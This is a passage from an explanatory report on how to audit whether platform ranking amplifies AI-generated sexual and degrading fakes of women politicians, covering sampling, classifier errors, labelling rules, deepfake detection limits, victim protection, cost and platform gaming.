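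Test accounts can't supply samples this large. Each feed needs ten million views, or 50,000 sessions at 200 videos a session. At one session a day, the 160 accounts that Tan and colleagues ran on YouTube would need 312 days, and another 312 for the comparison feed. Data donation can collect enough views, as the Danish TikTok study did, but only from a small group of volunteers and without a comparison feed. The audit therefore needs the platform's own records, obtained through a regulator's powers or as vetted research under the DSA.

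The interval accounts only for sampling error, though. If a single viral fake supplied 200 of the 300 cases in the ranked feed and 20 of the 100 in the comparison feed, removing it would leave 100 and 80, a ratio of 1.25 with an interval that includes 1. The platform would have amplified one fake tenfold and the rest little, if at all, which calls for a different remedy than broad amplification does. An audit should therefore publish the ratio with and without the fake that supplies the most cases.

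A single woman can dominate the results in the same way. *Malign Creativity* (2021), a report from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, collected over 336,000 abusive posts about 13 women politicians, shared by more than 190,000 users on six platforms in two months. Kamala Harris was the target of 78% of the recorded abuse. With the same split, 234 of the audit's 300 cases would concern one woman and 66 would concern all the others, so the ratio would mostly describe her. A handful of cases per woman is too few to calculate the typical woman's ratio, but the auditor can at least calculate one ratio for the most famous woman and another for the rest.

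### Finding 30 cases in a million

Nobody can look at ten million posts, so software has to narrow them down. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts posts into abuse and everything else, catches 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless posts. That sounds excellent, but the abuse is so rare that nearly all the flags are wrong:

| | Ranked feed | Comparison feed |
|---|---|---|
| Views sampled | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
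| Views of abuse | 300 | 100 |
| Views of abuse that the classifier flags | 270 | 90 |
| Harmless views that it flags | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.6% | 0.9% |

An auditor who only counted flags would find about 10,270 in one feed and 10,090 in the other, a ratio of 1.02, and would miss the threefold amplification. People therefore have to check what the classifier flags. Removing the false positives leaves 270 and 90, a ratio of 3.

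This comparison works only if the classifier misses the same share of abuse in both feeds. If the ranked feed favours abusive jokes that are harder for software to recognise, the classifier might catch 60% of the abuse there and 90% in the comparison feed, and a true ratio of 3 would be measured as 2. The auditor therefore also needs to estimate what the classifier missed in each feed.

Checking a few thousand unflagged posts at random would almost certainly find nothing. It is better to check posts at different rates, depending on how suspicious the classifier finds them:

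1. People check every one of the 10,270 flagged views.
2. They check one in ten of the next 100,000 most suspicious views. Each case they find there counts as ten.
3. They check one in a thousand of the rest. Each case counts as a thousand.

This design takes about 30,000 checks for each feed. If the first group contains 270 cases and the checkers find two in the second, where each counts as ten, the estimate is 270 + 20 = 290. The estimates are right on average, but a single chance find in the third group would add 1,000 cases and make that week's figure unreliable. The auditor should publish how many cases came from each group so that readers can see when this has happened.

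Amnesty International and the company Element AI used this kind of weighting in a study of abuse on Twitter in 2017. They added 60,000 tweets picked out by a classifier to a representative sample of 215,000, then reweighted the results (Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues, 2019, *A large-scale crowd-sourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians*). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a modern version that draws a daily sample from all views. A language model that can also interpret pictures labels the sample, and the team checks its labels against examples with known answers.

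### Abuse that software doesn't recognise

The Wilson Center researchers coined the term "malign creativity" for coded language, memes that depend on context, and other tactics for evading detection. They considered it the greatest obstacle to acting against online abuse of women.

Comer, Work and colleagues (2021, *#ContextMatters*) ran ParityBOT, a program that posted an encouraging tweet whenever it detected a toxic one aimed at a woman candidate. During Canada's 2019 election, it collected 471 tweets containing "Climate Barbie", an insult aimed at Catherine McKenna, a former environment minister, but classed only 24 as toxic. It also missed nearly all the tweets that called Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, "Cindy", though some of those may have been harmless.

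Today's language models would do much better with a nickname as well known as "Climate Barbie", but abusers invent new ones in every campaign. The auditor should ask each candidate's staff, and people who monitor local-language media, for the nicknames, spellings and images that opponents use against her. The platform can then check the views it recorded in the first week for a term discovered in the last. If it keeps only each day's classifier results, it can't find that earlier abuse.

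### Labelling rules

People need rules too. The following would cover most of the cases that have come up in this field:

| Post | Treatment |
|---|---|
| AI picture of a minister in a bikini, captioned as a joke | Counted; a joke doesn't supply her consent |
| AI video of a mayor kissing a colleague | Counted; it invents sexual conduct to discredit her |
| AI picture of a politician without the hijab she always wears | Counted, although it shows no nudity |
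| AI cartoon of a minister steering a ship onto rocks | Not counted; it criticises her record, and nobody would think it real |
| Harsh post about her voting record, with a real photograph | Not counted |
| Coded sexist nickname under a real photograph | Separate count; it is abuse but not synthetic |
| News report with a blurred frame, or her own post condemning the fake | Separate count |
| Her cloned voice promoting an investment | Separate count, as fraud |

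The hijab example comes from *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* by the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked on platform safety. The institute argues that using a real person's likeness without consent is a harm even if the result isn't sexual. An audit can use a narrower definition, because counting every unauthorised likeness would include most political satire, and the ratio would then measure something much broader than harassment.

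The institute's case also shows why an auditor can't rely on a platform's own labels. Several users reported a video to Meta as a non-consensual AI impersonation. Meta assessed it only under its rules on nudity, found no violation and restricted it to adults. No report reached a human reviewer. A prevalence figure that covers only rule-breaking content, as Facebook's does, would not have counted any view of that video as harmful.

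Some satire will be hard to classify, such as an AI video of a minister drunk at a summit. Two people should label each post separately, and a third should decide when they disagree. If the dispute is about the rules themselves, the auditor can publish the ratio with and without the disputed cases. For example, if 60 of the 300 cases in the ranked feed and 10 of the 100 in the comparison feed are disputed, the ratio is 3.0 with them and 2.7 without them, so the way satire is classified hardly affects the result.

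Training the labellers makes a large difference. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the Amnesty study, three experts had an agreement score of 0.54 on whether a tweet was abusive, and volunteers scored 0.26. On the type of abuse, the experts scored 0.74 and the volunteers 0.16. Comer and colleagues gave three reviewers almost no instructions, and their agreement score was 0.22. Of the 355 tweets the software had flagged, the reviewers judged only 184 to be toxic.

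But high agreement can also mean that the labellers miss the same things. Comer and colleagues' three reviewers were all white and had similar backgrounds. An audit needs labellers who speak the language, know the campaign and support different parties, even if that lowers the kappa a little.

### Why AI labels can't do the work

An audit can't rely on platforms' labels to find AI-generated content, because platforms often fail to apply them despite promising to. In 2025, the online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. In a second test in March 2026, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

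The gaps in labelling aren't random, which is a bigger problem for an audit than the low totals. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But someone making a sexual fake will probably choose a tool that doesn't mark its output.

Missing labels distort the ratio only if they are more common in one feed than in the other. Suppose the ranking shows labelled posts to fewer people. A third of the fakes carry a label, and the ratio is 1.5 for those and 3.75 for the rest. The overall ratio is 3, but an auditor who looked only at labelled posts would report 1.5.

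Detection software is no substitute for labellers. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. The Integrity Institute considers deepfake detectors too unreliable for a platform of Meta's size and recommends looking for the harm instead of the technology. That is good advice for an audit, so the labellers first decide whether a post is sexual or degrading and whether the woman agreed to it. They then record how sure they are that AI was involved, using an original photograph, a fact-check or the woman's denial as evidence.

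### Reports before and after the vote

An audit that appears a year after an election can't help anyone who stood in it. A better timetable has four stages:

1. Three months before the vote, the auditor publishes the scenario and the method, and starts a four-week baseline sample.
2. During the last four weeks, the platform draws a sample every day and keeps the view records of posts it removes.
3. About ten days before the vote, the auditor publishes a short report with the prevalence and the ratio for each platform.
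4. After a further four-week sample, the auditor publishes the full results.

With 2.5 million views from each feed in a week, the early report could place the true ratio between 1.9 and 4.7 if it measured a ratio of 3. That would show that the platform was amplifying the abuse, but not that one week was worse than the next. The company would still have ten days to change a setting. One change the Integrity Institute suggests is to stop recommending a reported post until a person has reviewed it.

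Publishing during a campaign may send people looking for the fakes. The early report should therefore name platforms but not politicians, and it should not describe any image in enough detail for a reader to search for it.

In the later sample, only the ratio between the two feeds reliably shows whether a change worked, because people lose interest in making fakes of candidates after polling day. If views of abuse fall from 30 to 12 per million in the ranked feed and from 10 to 4 in the comparison feed, the company can report a 60% drop in exposure. But the ratio is still 3, so the ranking probably hasn't improved.

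Meßmer and Degeling provide a template for the full audit report. It covers who paid for the audit, whom the auditors consulted, which scenarios they tested, how they measured and what the platform should change. An audit of distribution should also report the number of cases behind every ratio, views per person as well as per million, how closely the labellers agreed, and the share of views that came before removal.

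### Protecting the women in the images

An audit of abusive images could easily create another collection of them. The auditor can avoid much of this risk by working with the digital fingerprints that platforms use to block known images, and never holding the images themselves. The auditor collects fingerprints of known fakes from the women targeted, or from organisations they trust, and sends the list to the platform. The platform searches its records, including those of removed posts, and reports the number of views for each fingerprint by day and by place.

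Fingerprints miss new fakes, so they complement the random sample. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much exposure came from fakes that no one had found. Suppose a platform delivers two billion views in a country during the campaign, and 30 of every million sampled views are of abuse, which implies about 60,000 views in total. If known fakes account for 45,000 of those, then about a quarter of the exposure came from undiscovered fakes.

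Relying on victims' reports alone would miss that quarter and unfairly burden the victims. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) reports interviews with 13 people whose intimate images others had shared, and describes platforms' reporting processes as "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". Thirteen interviews can't establish how common such experiences are, but they are reason enough not to base an audit on the number of completed reporting forms.

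The random sample requires people to look at images. They should do so on the platform's secure systems, with pictures blurred by default and no way to copy them. Some of these precautions are legally required. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, and a researcher's good intentions may be no defence. EU data protection law restricts the storage of information about a person's sex life, and a regulator might well apply that to a fake. Auditors also shouldn't post fakes of real women to measure how far they spread. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, which tested X's reporting system, used nude images of people who don't exist.

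Consent is harder, because asking a woman whether the audit may count fakes of her could reveal to her that they exist. The auditor could write to every candidate, women and men, before the campaign and offer three choices: to hear about anything the audit finds, to hear nothing, or to have no labeller look at suspected images of them. If too many choose the last option, the audit will lose cases, probably the worst ones. The auditor could still include fingerprint counts for those candidates if they agree. The audit should not publish any result about a named woman without her permission.

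Facial recognition would find more fakes, but searching ten million views for candidates' faces means scanning everyone else's face too. The Integrity Institute would accept a facial recognition system if people join it voluntarily, it is used only to prevent abuse, and outsiders test it for bias, because such systems make more mistakes with some minorities. An audit can mostly do without facial recognition by using names, captions and the pictures already in circulation.

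### Who does the audit, and what it costs

The platform shouldn't choose the auditor. Meßmer and Degeling warn of "audit-washing", in which companies use audits to legitimise what they were doing anyway. They cite an audit of Pymetrics, a company that uses AI to assess job applicants. Critics objected that the researchers had taken the company's money and limited themselves to technical questions. A regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the platform, much as Ofcom can with a skilled person's report.

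Reviewing two feeds over three periods would cost about €120,000, a thousandth of the EU's fine on X. If two people each spend 30 seconds on each of 30,000 views, one feed takes about 500 hours per period, for a total of 3,000 hours at €40 an hour. Engineering and legal work would add to that, as would auditing each further part of the platform, and companies will object to the cost. Replies under politicians' posts should be much cheaper to audit because abuse is more common there. If one view in a thousand is abusive, 100,000 views include 100 cases.

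Large platforms have also built much of what this audit needs. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. Adding a comparison feed and an outsider's definition of abuse would take less work than building an audit from scratch. Cost is a stronger objection for small platforms, where an auditor could run only the fingerprint count.

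This audit doesn't need viewing histories, which platforms could not hand over without raising serious privacy objections. For each sampled view, the auditor needs only the post, the time, the part of the platform where it appeared and whether the viewer followed the account. The platform can keep viewers' identities to itself and count the distinct viewers. The audit excludes private messages, so it will miss images that spread through them, as those of Gráinne Seoige did.

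Gaming is the most difficult of the three. A company that knows the audit's search terms can ban those terms. Meßmer and Degeling describe how banning hashtags could lower the measured prevalence of self-harm content while users moved to new hashtags. Random sampling of views mostly prevents this, because it doesn't depend on search terms. A company could also behave well only during the audit, so the auditor should choose the sampling days afterwards, from records that the platform must keep for the whole campaign.

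A platform could also improve its figures by deleting anything that might be abuse, including satire and criticism. Meta publishes an estimate of its "precision", the share of the content it acted on that broke its rules, and explains the method in *Precision* (2025). The auditor should make a similar estimate for removed posts about candidates, using the audit's own rules.

The company could also supply false or incomplete records. As an easy check, auditors can compare figures the company has had to publish more than once.

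*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) applies this check to platforms' counts of the child sexual exploitation reports they submit, which should match the totals from the US clearinghouse that receives them, and to old figures that platforms republish in later files.

An auditor can check whether a platform's records are complete by asking volunteers to donate their viewing histories, since every view in them should appear in the records. If 100 people donate 1,000 views each and the platform has lost 1% of its records at random, about 1,000 of the donated views will be missing. This wouldn't catch a company that removed only the fakes, because at 30 fake views per million, the volunteers would have seen only about three in total. To detect this, the auditor should save the public view counts of known fakes while they are still online and compare them with the counts the platform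 later reports.
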